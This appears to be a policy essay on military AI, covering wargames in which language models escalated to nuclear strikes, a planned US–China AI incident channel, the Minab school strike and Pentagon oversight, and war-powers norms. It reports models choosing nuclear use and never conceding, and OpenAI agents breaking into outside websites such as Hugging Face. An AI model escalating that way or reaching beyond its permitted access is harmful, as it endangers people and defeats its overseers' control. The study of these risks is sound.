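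This happened in much the same way as the invented clash. Programs that their owners considered sensible reacted to each other's output as if it were news about the world, and people understood what had happened only afterwards. A British trader later admitted placing fake orders that day, which suggests that an opponent who understood two such programs could provoke them on purpose.

The way the crash ended has no counterpart in war. The futures exchange's software halted trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and prices began to rise. The exchange could do this because all the traders had to obey it, but no authority can stop two hostile armies at once. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of the worst trades later, and a missile strike can't be undone that way. Investors had a reason to buy when prices fell absurdly low, so the market recovered, whereas a government whose soldiers have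 just died has an incentive to escalate.

Physical limits slow war in ways that don't apply to markets. Missiles take minutes to fly, launchers run out of missiles, and ships cannot move as fast as orders. The comparison with markets fits cyber operations best, since they are as fast as trading programs and some of their effects are reversible. For missiles and drones, it shows that an unwanted clash could plausibly start, but it is much weaker evidence of how far the clash would go.

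### What wargames have found

In 2020 researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, led by Yuna Huh Wong, published the results of a wargame set in a future East Asia. Players represented the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea, all of which had advanced autonomous forces. The speed of those forces led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. The researchers argued that machines would be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those meant to de-escalate. These findings come from a single game with human players and imagined weapons, so they show one way a crisis could go wrong but not how often it would.

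A study by Payne, a scholar at King's College London, has more data and tests something different. Three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players announced what they would do, then chose what they actually did without seeing the other's choice. They picked from 30 options described in words, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a player's choice with a more violent one and told only that player it was an accident.

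At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, and the models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in most of them. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because a random accident worsened an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a token gesture to surrender. The closest they came was returning to the starting position.

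Twelve games had a deadline, and nine had no limit except a cap of 40 turns. Only the last column of the table includes games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Share of all its games with tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79 percent |

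A deadline changed GPT-5.2's moves the most and hardly changed Claude's. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In one game it was restrained for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the last turn.

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully isolate the effect of the deadlines, because each was part of a particular scenario. One scenario was about the survival of a regime, which might make a player desperate even without a time limit. The sample is also small, with only four open-ended games between GPT-5.2 and a rival. He still thinks the time limit is the more likely cause, because the models behaved consistently across scenarios.

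These deadlines made defeat final at a known moment, but they did not limit how much a model could reason in a turn. A losing player had nothing to gain by waiting, which is also the reasoning behind the "last good chance" to act in the law of self-defence. The study may therefore be more relevant to imminence than to machine speed.

Other studies have had similar results. According to Payne, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simpler war scenarios. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found the models considerably more aggressive. Payne's study had no human players for comparison.

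These results do not show how likely a real war is. A language model has nothing at stake, and may be imitating the thrillers and strategy books in its training data. The players in a wargame know that the war is not real. Payne's game also declared a winner every time, which rewards fighting on in a way that real crises often do not. The results are a reason for officials to distrust a language model's advice in a crisis until someone has tested it against experienced people. They are much weaker evidence about the radar-driven systems that would be used in a strait.

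### How AI could buy time

Horowitz and colleagues worry about fighting at machine speed, but they also argue that well-designed automation could give leaders more time in a nuclear crisis. It can process information quickly, carry orders reliably and reduce human error. If a warning centre can compare its sensors faster, a president has more time to think. Horowitz and colleagues expect risky uses of autonomy to appeal most to states that doubt their ability to retaliate after a first strike, so the governments with the most dangerous reasons to automate are also the least likely to use the time saved for reflection.

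Automated defences can also give governments more time. A government whose interceptors stop a drone attack has no deaths to avenge and can wait for an explanation. Uncrewed weapons may also make losses easier to accept. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found it much harder to call off the strike if the aircraft had carried a crew.

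Slovic and Lin (2026), however, warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems may speed up escalation and flood leaders with information. A president who gets five more minutes but fifty more reports may be worse off. Whether AI adds time for judgement seems to depend less on the technology than on where a government uses it. Speeding up detection and interception tends to give leaders more time to decide whether to retaliate, while automating retaliation leaves them none.

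### Human checks and agreed pauses

That suggests a simple rule. Software may defend against incoming weapons by itself, but a person must approve any strike on another state's territory or on a crewed ship or aircraft. Under it, the exchange in the invented strait would have ended with four drones shot down and a fifth lost. The rule depends on facts a machine can check, such as where a launcher is, and a state can adopt it without waiting for an agreement. The drawback is that a coastal battery could keep firing while officers deliberate, and an enemy who knew the rule might exploit it. The danger is modest when only drones are at risk and much greater when the battery is firing at a ship with 300 people aboard.

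Marwala calls measures of this kind deliberate friction. He would also limit how quickly models can retrain on new data without human oversight, and would require systems to keep records that investigators can audit. He points out that control depends on where the software runs. A government can monitor and interrupt a system that runs in a central data centre. It has much less control over software on a drone, and almost none over software inside a missile already in flight, so any check has to come before launch.

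Rivals could also agree on pauses like the one the futures exchange imposed. One partial precedent is the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, in which the US and Soviet navies promised not to aim their guns and missiles at each other's ships in mock attacks, agreed on signals and met every year to review complaints. A version for autonomous forces might include a signal that a drone has malfunctioned, followed by several minutes in which neither side's systems fire first. Five seconds was enough for traders' programs, but people would need longer to find out what happened.

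The weakness is that an attacker could easily send the same signal by falsely claiming a malfunction. In a real crisis the other side would have no way to check the claim at once, just as Payne's players could not tell an accident from an attack. Annual meetings might help, because officers who have spent years comparing records of small incidents have some idea of whether the other side tells the truth about them.

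### The US–China incident channel

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xi and President Biden had discussed one near San Francisco in 2023, and officials met in Switzerland the next year. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), people who attended said that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the talks to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that China saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. He also said the incoming Trump team showed little interest, until alarm over Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, led both governments to revive the idea in the spring of 2026.

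Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed the arrangement to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before the September summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a wider dialogue on AI would meet by November. The channel is a separate commitment, which both governments described in similar terms, according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* in The Straits Times. But InfoCom noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share.

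In early November Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the reported outcome was the unwritten understanding about human involvement in military operations. By early December neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working.

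Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on which incidents the channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected notices when an autonomous AI agent broke into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wanted both leaders told quickly if an incident touched nuclear command systems.

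These are mostly accidents with civilian AI. None is a clash between armed drones, which the existing military lines could presumably handle. The channel could still matter in a military crisis. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, pointed to the OpenAI agents that hacked into outside websites during 2026. If similar agents entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking. A prompt and believable explanation could keep an accident from being mistaken for the start of a war.

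A government cannot explain an incident until it knows what happened. OpenAI's technical report on the most serious of these cases, the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, dates the attack to 11–13 July and says the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, so a hotline would have carried no useful information for a week.

Washington also cannot be sure that a company would tell it about an incident. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, and bills to require it have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines. Beijing has more power over its companies but divides it among several agencies, some of which lack the technical staff to judge an incident.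 Triolo thinks that each government needs a domestic reporting system before the two can agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without capable agencies behind it, the leaders' endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process".

Supporters often cite the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Al-Sayed (2026) explains in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the centers grew out of a 1987 US–Soviet agreement and run around the clock. Their staff pass routine notices, such as word of a coming missile test, so both sides know that the line works and who is on it. These notices are easier to define than AI incidents because everyone agrees on what a missile launch is.

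War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the channel as a voluntary confidence-building measure without verification or enforcement, not as arms control. By that standard, it would be worth having even if it carried only a few routine messages a year. Relations have meanwhile soured again. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that the US government warned American companies at the end of November about the growing risks of doing business in China, and that Beijing called new limits on its access to advanced chips economic coercion. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

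## Investigation and oversight after a strike

When officers have less time to examine a target, they miss more errors, so it matters more that someone finds them afterwards. A review can reveal that a database is out of date before another officer relies on it. Expecting a review also gives everyone involved a reason to take care.

Reviews also need to be fast when a campaign is fast. If a whole target list relies on one stale source, the same mistake can recur many times in a week, so findings are most useful within days. In March 2026 the Pentagon opened a formal investigation into the strike on a school in Minab, the worst known error of the 38-day air war on Iran, but had not published the result by late November.

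A review needs records of what people and software did, staff with time to read them, and someone outside the chain of command who can demand the findings.

### From the strike to a consequence

After a strike, analysts compare images to see whether the weapon destroyed its target. These images are a poor way to count civilian dead because they can show a collapsed roof but not who was underneath. Most reports of civilian deaths come from families, journalists and monitoring groups, and military staff then have to match each report to a particular strike. Wilbanks and Chappell cite an Airwars count of 17,000 US and Israeli targets in 40 days, a pace that makes this matching hard.

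If 1 percent of the 13,000 US targets led to a report of civilian harm, and each report took 40 hours to examine, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 2.6 years to examine them all. Ten people would need about three months. Central Command had about ten people working on civilian harm before the Pentagon cut the team to one.

An investigator who confirms the harm must then find out why the site was on the target list. The investigator could ask the analysts when they built the list by hand, but if software ranked the target, the officer who approved the strike may know only that it appeared near the top.

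Congress learns of confirmed cases mainly through an annual report required by section 1057 of an earlier defence act. It is due each May and covers the previous year, so the report on the Iran war is not due until 14 months after the war began. According to Military Times, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA pointed out at the September hearing on military AI that the Pentagon does not have to state in the report whether AI contributed to an incident.

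An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, and the Army did not brief their families on its investigation until mid-November. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages. The investigators recommended no discipline, but according to International Business Times UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*, they were establishing facts, not looking for misconduct. Discipline usually requires a separate inquiry. The victims were American and no targeting software was at issue, so neither AI nor indifference to foreigners can fully explain such delays.

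### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), legal scholar Ashley Deeks describes two obstacles to oversight that reinforce each other when militaries use AI. An AI system is a black box when even its users cannot reconstruct how it reached a result. National security agencies are a second black box, because secrecy hides their work from the public, most legislators and usually judges.

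Secrecy and opacity are each easier to deal with alone. Outside researchers can test an opaque commercial model thousands of times and publish its errors. A secret raid planned by people leaves witnesses whom an investigator with a security clearance can question. When a system is both secret and opaque, the investigator may gain access and still not understand what the software did, while the engineers who might understand it lack clearance or work for the company that sold it.

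Deeks looks to Congress and the executive branch's own lawyers and inspectors to scrutinise military AI, but also to technology companies and allied governments, which sometimes know more than legislators do. A company could explain its software better than a general could, but it also has an interest in protecting its contract.

Sometimes the obstacle to an investigation is a missing record rather than opaque software. According to Newswav, an investigation by the Independent and Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first known civilian killed in strikes that the US military acknowledged carrying out with AI's help. The Pentagon has reportedly said it could not determine whether it had used AI in certain strikes in 2024. If so, nobody could investigate whether the software had made a mistake in those strikes.

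### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its sources, all anonymous officials, said some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

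Estimates of the number killed vary:

- In the first days, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died. Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, could not confirm the figure.
- In March, Iranian officials gave totals between 168 and 180, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), which also quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted them.
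- In early April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, made up of 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, reports this breakdown.
- In September, Bloomberg put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

The prosecutor's count is probably the best of these, since it is itemised and lower than the earlier Iranian claims. In September, Military Times was still citing UN and Iranian officials for a count of at least 168. The US government has not confirmed any figure.

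The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images show that walls separated the two by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website, but the targeting database still classed the building as a military facility. Investigators concluded early on that Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026).

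Bloomberg's sources said that an analyst recorded the change as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The people choosing targets therefore did not see the warning for about seven years, a period that spanned several administrations and began long before the rush of February 2026.

The rush removed chances to catch the error. Officials blamed it on the order to make the first day overwhelming, which left less time to finalise targets. Maven condensed hours of work on target lists into several minutes, and the school was among the recommended targets for day one. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which the officials described as relying too heavily on AI. It is not clear why the staff expected this.

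Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Its chief technology officer called Bloomberg's account inaccurate, according to *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight* (2026), published by Palantalk, a newsletter that follows the company. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir later added a feature that re-checks the intelligence behind a target, and that the feature had already caught some anomalies. This does not prove that the old version malfunctioned, but it does suggest that software could have made the check that the staff thought it was making.

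People can make the same kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because intelligence officers had misidentified the building and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. AI may have added speed and misplaced trust at Minab. The known failures there were stale data, unconnected systems and missing staff. These are easy to understand, so the case supports Deeks's concern about secrecy more than her concern about opaque software. The software's opacity would matter more if someone asked why Maven ranked the school so high.

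After the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a US envoy explained the errors to the Chinese government within about six weeks, and within a year the CIA had dismissed one officer and reprimanded others. China could have retaliated diplomatically if the United States had given no explanation, but Iran did not have that option because it was already at war with the United States.

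A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Minab strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission reached the same conclusion about a strike that killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd. The mission's report is not binding, but prosecutors could use it later. The Pentagon declined to comment on it.

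Investigators also need to establish when the missiles hit. According to photo captions from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, two strikes were 40 minutes apart, but a munitions specialist consulted by Reuters thought the explosions were simultaneous or nearly so. If the strikes were 40 minutes apart, a quick look at the damage from the first might have prevented the second.

### What members of Congress asked and were told

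On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Hegseth promised the next day that investigators would find the truth and that "we'll share it when we have it". In May Admiral Cooper, who heads Central Command and had ordered the investigation, told Congress he was committed to transparency. But according to The Intercept (2026), he also dismissed reports of civilian casualties that month and said the US had no means to corroborate reported strikes on schools and hospitals.

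Legislators had to rely on unnamed officials for much of what they knew. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a member of the Armed Services Committee, said she had "no reason to believe" AI had played any part in targeting in Iran but needed to know "for a fact", according to *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from Iran's Mehr News Agency. The Pentagon disclosed more in court. In June its chief AI officer submitted a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Wilbanks and Chappell, he stated that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used for strikes in the Iran war. His declaration does not show that Grok had anything to do with the school.

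In July CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. More than 70 Democrats wrote again on 8 October. A week later Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the findings until after the November elections at the earliest, although officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. A Pentagon official said it was still under way, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

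Public pressure came mostly from Democrats, though in September Thomas Massie, a Republican representative, cited Minab in a resolution to impeach Hegseth. A letter from members of the minority party has no legal force, and only a committee or a chamber can compel an answer.

### The inspector general's review

The Pentagon had built an organisation to prevent and examine such errors. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, it adopted a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions to reduce civilian harm. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. By the end of September 2025, the deadline for the whole plan, it had fully completed none of the 11.

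Some of the programme's problems predate the Trump administration. Fifteen parts of the department struggled to hire qualified staff, and the steering committee did not assign lead offices until December 2024. Then, in February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the steering committee had already stopped meeting, staff had left or moved to other jobs, and the department had ended funding for a civilian-harm data platform that was due to start work in October 2025.

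That platform could have helped Cooper's staff corroborate reports from Iran. The inspector general warned that the department may not comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The policy chief partly agreed with the report but rejected its recommendation to plan for compliance. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

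Just Security notes doubts about the inspector general's independence because Trump had dismissed the previous one. A former Pentagon official in charge of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash" that understated the damage. These criticisms suggest that the report is too mild, which makes its findings of decline more credible.

Several civilian-harm teams lost about 90 percent of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the error. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report which found that the department's civilian protection centre had also scrapped a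 records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up its work. An assistant may help a small staff read more, but only if the records are available.

Some officers argue that these safeguards suit long counter-insurgency campaigns, not a war with a power such as China. The retired Air Force general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be useful at the pace and scale of a war between major powers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. This is a reasonable objection to a long review of each mobile launcher, but it has little bearing on a building that had not moved and was on a list drawn up before the war. Central Command's leaders told Hegseth's staff that the programme improved accuracy and made them "more lethal", according to Defense One (2026). In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy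 chief proposed restarting it, The Advocate reported.

### What software would have to record

Software can keep better records than a human staff. People forget conversations, and their memories change after a disaster. In the Vincennes case, the ship's data contradicted the crew's account. A system like Maven could store every image an officer opened and the second a commander approved the strike. These records could also show patterns that interviews would not, such as how the average time per approval changed over a week.

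The records would have to answer the questions an investigator asks. For a case like Minab, the following would help.

| What to record | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| Source and date of each image and database entry behind the target | How old the evidence was |
| What the screen showed each person, including warnings | Whether the approver could have known its age |
| What each person opened, and for how long | Whether anyone checked the latest image |
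| Software version, inputs and output, saved at the time | What the software recommended, without having to run it again |
| Targets that officers rejected, with reasons | Whether people ever disagreed with the software |
| Later reports of harm, filed under the same target number | Whether errors share a cause |

Saving the original output matters because a rerun may not reproduce it. Joseph Chapa, the former officer who testified at the September hearing, said that small changes in the inputs to statistical AI systems can produce substantially different results. A saved output does not show why the system produced it, so the records would be most useful for finding errors in data and in human checking, which seem to have been the main problems at Minab.

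Logs also have limits. A log showing that a file was opened does not show that anyone read it, and officers who don't want to leave a record can settle a question by phone. A company that stores the logs could end up holding the evidence about its own product. A record also helps only if it reaches someone who needs it, and the 2019 analyst noted the change to the site in the wrong system.

### Reporting duties in the defence acts

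Section 1061 of the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and to give the reason and expected duration. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, calls this requirement small but critical, and notes that it does not limit the waivers. Congress would have learned nothing about Minab from such notices, because Maven is not a weapon under the directive and using it required no waiver.

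The drafts of the 2027 act go further. The House version would extend the directive to AI that supports or materially influences decisions to use force, and would require such systems to be auditable and traceable. One analyst called the extension to planning software a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The House version would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and the Senate version would create a repository of failures in autonomous weapons and military AI.

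The repository's coverage depends on what counts as a failure. If Maven correctly processed a wrong database entry, Palantir could say that nothing had failed, and the repository might not include the school. Wilbanks and Chappell found a similar gap in the Senate bills behind the draft. Most track technical faults, few require reports of civilian harm or of overreliance on software, and none provides for reviews after strikes in which AI contributed to harm. Klasing suggests adding AI to the annual casualty report. This would close part of that gap with little extra work, because the report already starts from the people killed, but the Pentagon would have to know when it had used AI.

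The House draft would also require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completion, and the Senate draft has similar language. But the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete, and it was still calling the Minab investigation unfinished months after officials described it as nearly done. A deadline set by calendar date would be harder to evade.

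Legal scholars have suggested questions for Congress to ask. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) ask how the Pentagon uses AI in targeting and what protects civilians. Wilbanks and Chappell ask how much time, information and independence an operator needs for human involvement to be a real safeguard. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asks how far the Pentagon verifies the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

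The Pentagon could partly answer these questions without disclosing a target or explaining an algorithm. It could report the median time per approval, the share of recommendations that officers rejected, and the number of strikes on sites whose latest image was more than a year old. If it cannot produce those figures, legislators would learn how little it records. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so their committee chairs will be able to subpoena the figures and the Minab report.

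## How the norms weaken, and how far speed explains it

Nearly all the approvals for the use of force still exist in law or written policy, but they can weaken in practice in at least four ways.

### Exceptions, precedents and empty approvals

Governments can make routine use of an exception meant for emergencies. Between 2013 and 2015, British governments asked the House of Commons three times to approve military action in Iraq or Syria, and lost once. In April 2018 Theresa May's government joined strikes on Syria without a prior vote, a week after the chemical attack that prompted them and two days before MPs were due back from their Easter break. She told the Commons that speed had been essential. In January 2024 Rishi Sunak's government bombed the Houthi movement in Yemen, also without a prior vote, after more than a week of public warnings. Both governments had time to coordinate with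 allies, so the urgency was at least partly their choice.

Presidents also use past operations that Congress neither authorised nor stopped as precedents for new ones. *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (2018) describes how Congress handled NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. The House tied 213–213 on a resolution to authorise the air strikes, rejected a declaration of war by 427 votes to 2, and declined to order the forces home. Twelve years later, the Justice Department's opinion on Libya listed that campaign among the operations presidents had carried out without specific authority from Congress, as evidence that they did not need it.

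Human approval can also remain a requirement but no longer involve judgement, as when a Patriot crew trained to trust its software approved the shot that brought down a British Tornado in 2003. The 20-second checks that an Israeli source described in Gaza would be a much larger example, if that account, which the army disputes, is accurate.

Finally, the public can stop expecting to be asked, though this is the hardest of these changes to document. In October 2017 militants killed four American soldiers in Niger. Senator Lindsey Graham, who sat on the Armed Services Committee, said he had not known that the United States had about 1,000 troops there, although presidents had mentioned the deployment in letters to Congress since 2013. Voters could hardly have expected a say in a deployment that a senator on that committee did not know about. But when pollsters ask, people still want Congress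 involved. In a CNN poll taken just after the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, about two thirds of Americans thought Trump should need its approval for further military action. That opinion does little to restrain presidents unless people also vote on it.

### Three decisions to fight

If speed were the main reason presidents bypass Congress, they would ask for a vote when they had time. The table compares three occasions when a president did not ask.

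| Use of force | Was there time for a vote? | Did the president seek one? | What role did AI have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, from June 1950 | Hardly any before the first order, but ample time during three years of war | No | None |
| Strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Yes, at least a week | No | None publicly known in the decision or the choice of sites |
| War with Iran, from February 2026 | Yes, during weeks of public threats | No | Large in proposing and ranking targets; none publicly known in the decision to fight |

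The case for urgency is strongest for Truman's first order in Korea, since Seoul fell three days after the invasion began. But Congress was in session, and on 28 June Senator Robert Taft, a leading Republican critic, said he would vote for a resolution approving the intervention. Truman never asked for one. Instead, on 3 July the State Department justified the intervention with a memorandum listing 85 earlier occasions on which presidents had used force without a declaration of war. Many of these were small landings to protect American citizens or property, whereas the Korean War killed more than 36,000 Americans.

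In June 2025, a week after Israel began bombing Iran, the White House announced that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join in. He ordered the attack two days later. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on the underground plant at Fordow and on a second site at Natanz, and a submarine fired missiles at a third near Isfahan. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that one officer had been studying Fordow since 2009. The operation was 15 years in the planning, so there was time for a debate, though secrecy may have been a reason to avoid one.

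Software greatly changed how US forces fought the 2026 war, but the published record does not establish whether it affected the decision to go to war. It might have done so indirectly, if it led advisers to expect a quick campaign and so made them more willing to recommend one.

These cases alone cannot show what makes presidents ask Congress for authorisation, because none of the presidents asked, so they need to be compared with wars that Congress did authorise. Congress voted before the ground wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, and it voted within days in September 2001, when the crisis was moving fastest. Presidents bombed Yugoslavia, Libya and Iran without a vote, though each time there were days or weeks to hold one. The expected number of American casualties distinguishes the two groups better than the time available. Exceptions include Korea and the 1989 invasion of Panama, in which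 about 27,000 US troops took part without a vote.

### Remote weapons and uncounted losses

*Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* explains why casualties might matter so much. It argues that presidents act alone more readily when few Americans die in a war, because voters notice the war less and government lawyers can call it too small to need Congress's approval, as they did over Libya. In the air war over Yugoslavia, US aircraft flew 23,208 of about 37,000 sorties, and no American died in combat. Estimates of civilian deaths range from 480 to 530.

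The chapter adds private contractors to the explanation. At the height of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US government employed more than 260,000 of them, and at times they outnumbered its troops in the two countries. Contractors also help to keep drones flying, which can take up to 350 people for a single 24-hour patrol by a Predator or Reaper. Contractors' deaths do not appear in the official military casualty count, so a war can appear to take fewer lives than it does.

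Drones only partly explain the Kosovo case. They found targets and sent back video there, but crewed aircraft did the bombing, so air power mattered more than the absence of a pilot. Drones do not explain Korea at all. They may best explain the boat strikes of 2025, when an official argued that the War Powers Resolution did not apply to the campaign because it used distant drones.

AI could therefore weaken the norm without making war faster, though faster war would weaken it further by leaving less time for losses to mount and for Congress to object.

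### Party loyalty and the wish to avoid blame

Legislators' views on war powers depend heavily on who is president. In the 1999 vote on the air strikes, most Democrats supported President Clinton and most Republicans opposed him. In June 2025, after the strikes on Iran, the Senate rejected a resolution against further hostilities by 47 votes to 53. Only Rand Paul, a Republican, and John Fetterman, a Democrat, voted against their parties. The first Senate vote on the 2026 war was also 47 to 53.

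Party loyalty explains why Congress so rarely stops a president better than it explains why presidents don't ask for approval. Trump would probably have won a vote in the first week of the 2026 war, since both chambers refused to end it. But a president who asks concedes that Congress's answer matters, which also worried Truman's allies in 1950. The long practice since Korea explains most of this reluctance, because each president inherits a legal position that a request to Congress might weaken.

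Many legislators would also prefer not to decide. In February 2015 President Obama sent Congress a draft authorisation for the war against the Islamic State, which had begun the previous summer, and neither chamber ever voted on it. A recorded vote can hurt a politician years later. In the 2008 presidential primaries, Barack Obama attacked Hillary Clinton for her vote for the Iraq war. Members who have not voted can wait to see how a war goes before praising or criticising it. Few admit to this motive, so the evidence for it is mostly how they behave. In 1999, for example, the House rejected measures to declare war over Kosovo, to end the war and to authorise it, all on the same day.

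These explanations account for most of what has happened to votes on war, and all of them would apply even in a slow crisis. Speed explains more about individual strikes, where a person may have only seconds to check a machine's recommendation. But commanders often set that pace themselves. At Minab, for example, nothing about the school required US forces to hit it on the first day.

### Whether states could lose the habit of restraint

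International relations scholars have suggested a slower way AI might weaken these norms. Erskine, who led the Australian project on AI and the decision to go to war, describes two dangers when leaders consult software about using force. They may feel that responsibility has passed to the software. They may also treat its estimate as certain, so that a doubtful case for war looks permissible.

Another version of the argument, which its proponents call "institutional atrophy", is that relying on software could make states worse at learning from criticism. States learn what other states will tolerate partly by being criticised, defending themselves and changing their procedures. This depends on officials who have argued over earlier decisions and remember why those decisions went wrong. If software takes over much of that work, the ministry may lose the people and habits through which it learns.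 Leaders might still speak sincerely of restraint, but criticism from abroad would have less effect inside the government.

The argument is still theoretical, and its proponents present it as something for later research to test. There is some evidence that states could come to depend on such tools. Between 2019 and 2021, a US special forces unit tested a system called Raven Sentry, which reportedly predicted insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with 70 percent accuracy. The company Rhombus Power says its models predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months ahead. But Raven Sentry's accuracy is hard to judge without the rate of false alarms, and Rhombus Power sells the product it is describing. Neither example shows a government becoming less restrained. The experiments on automation bias support the argument indirectly by showing that individuals defer to machines, but a ministry with lawyers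 and rival departments may behave differently.

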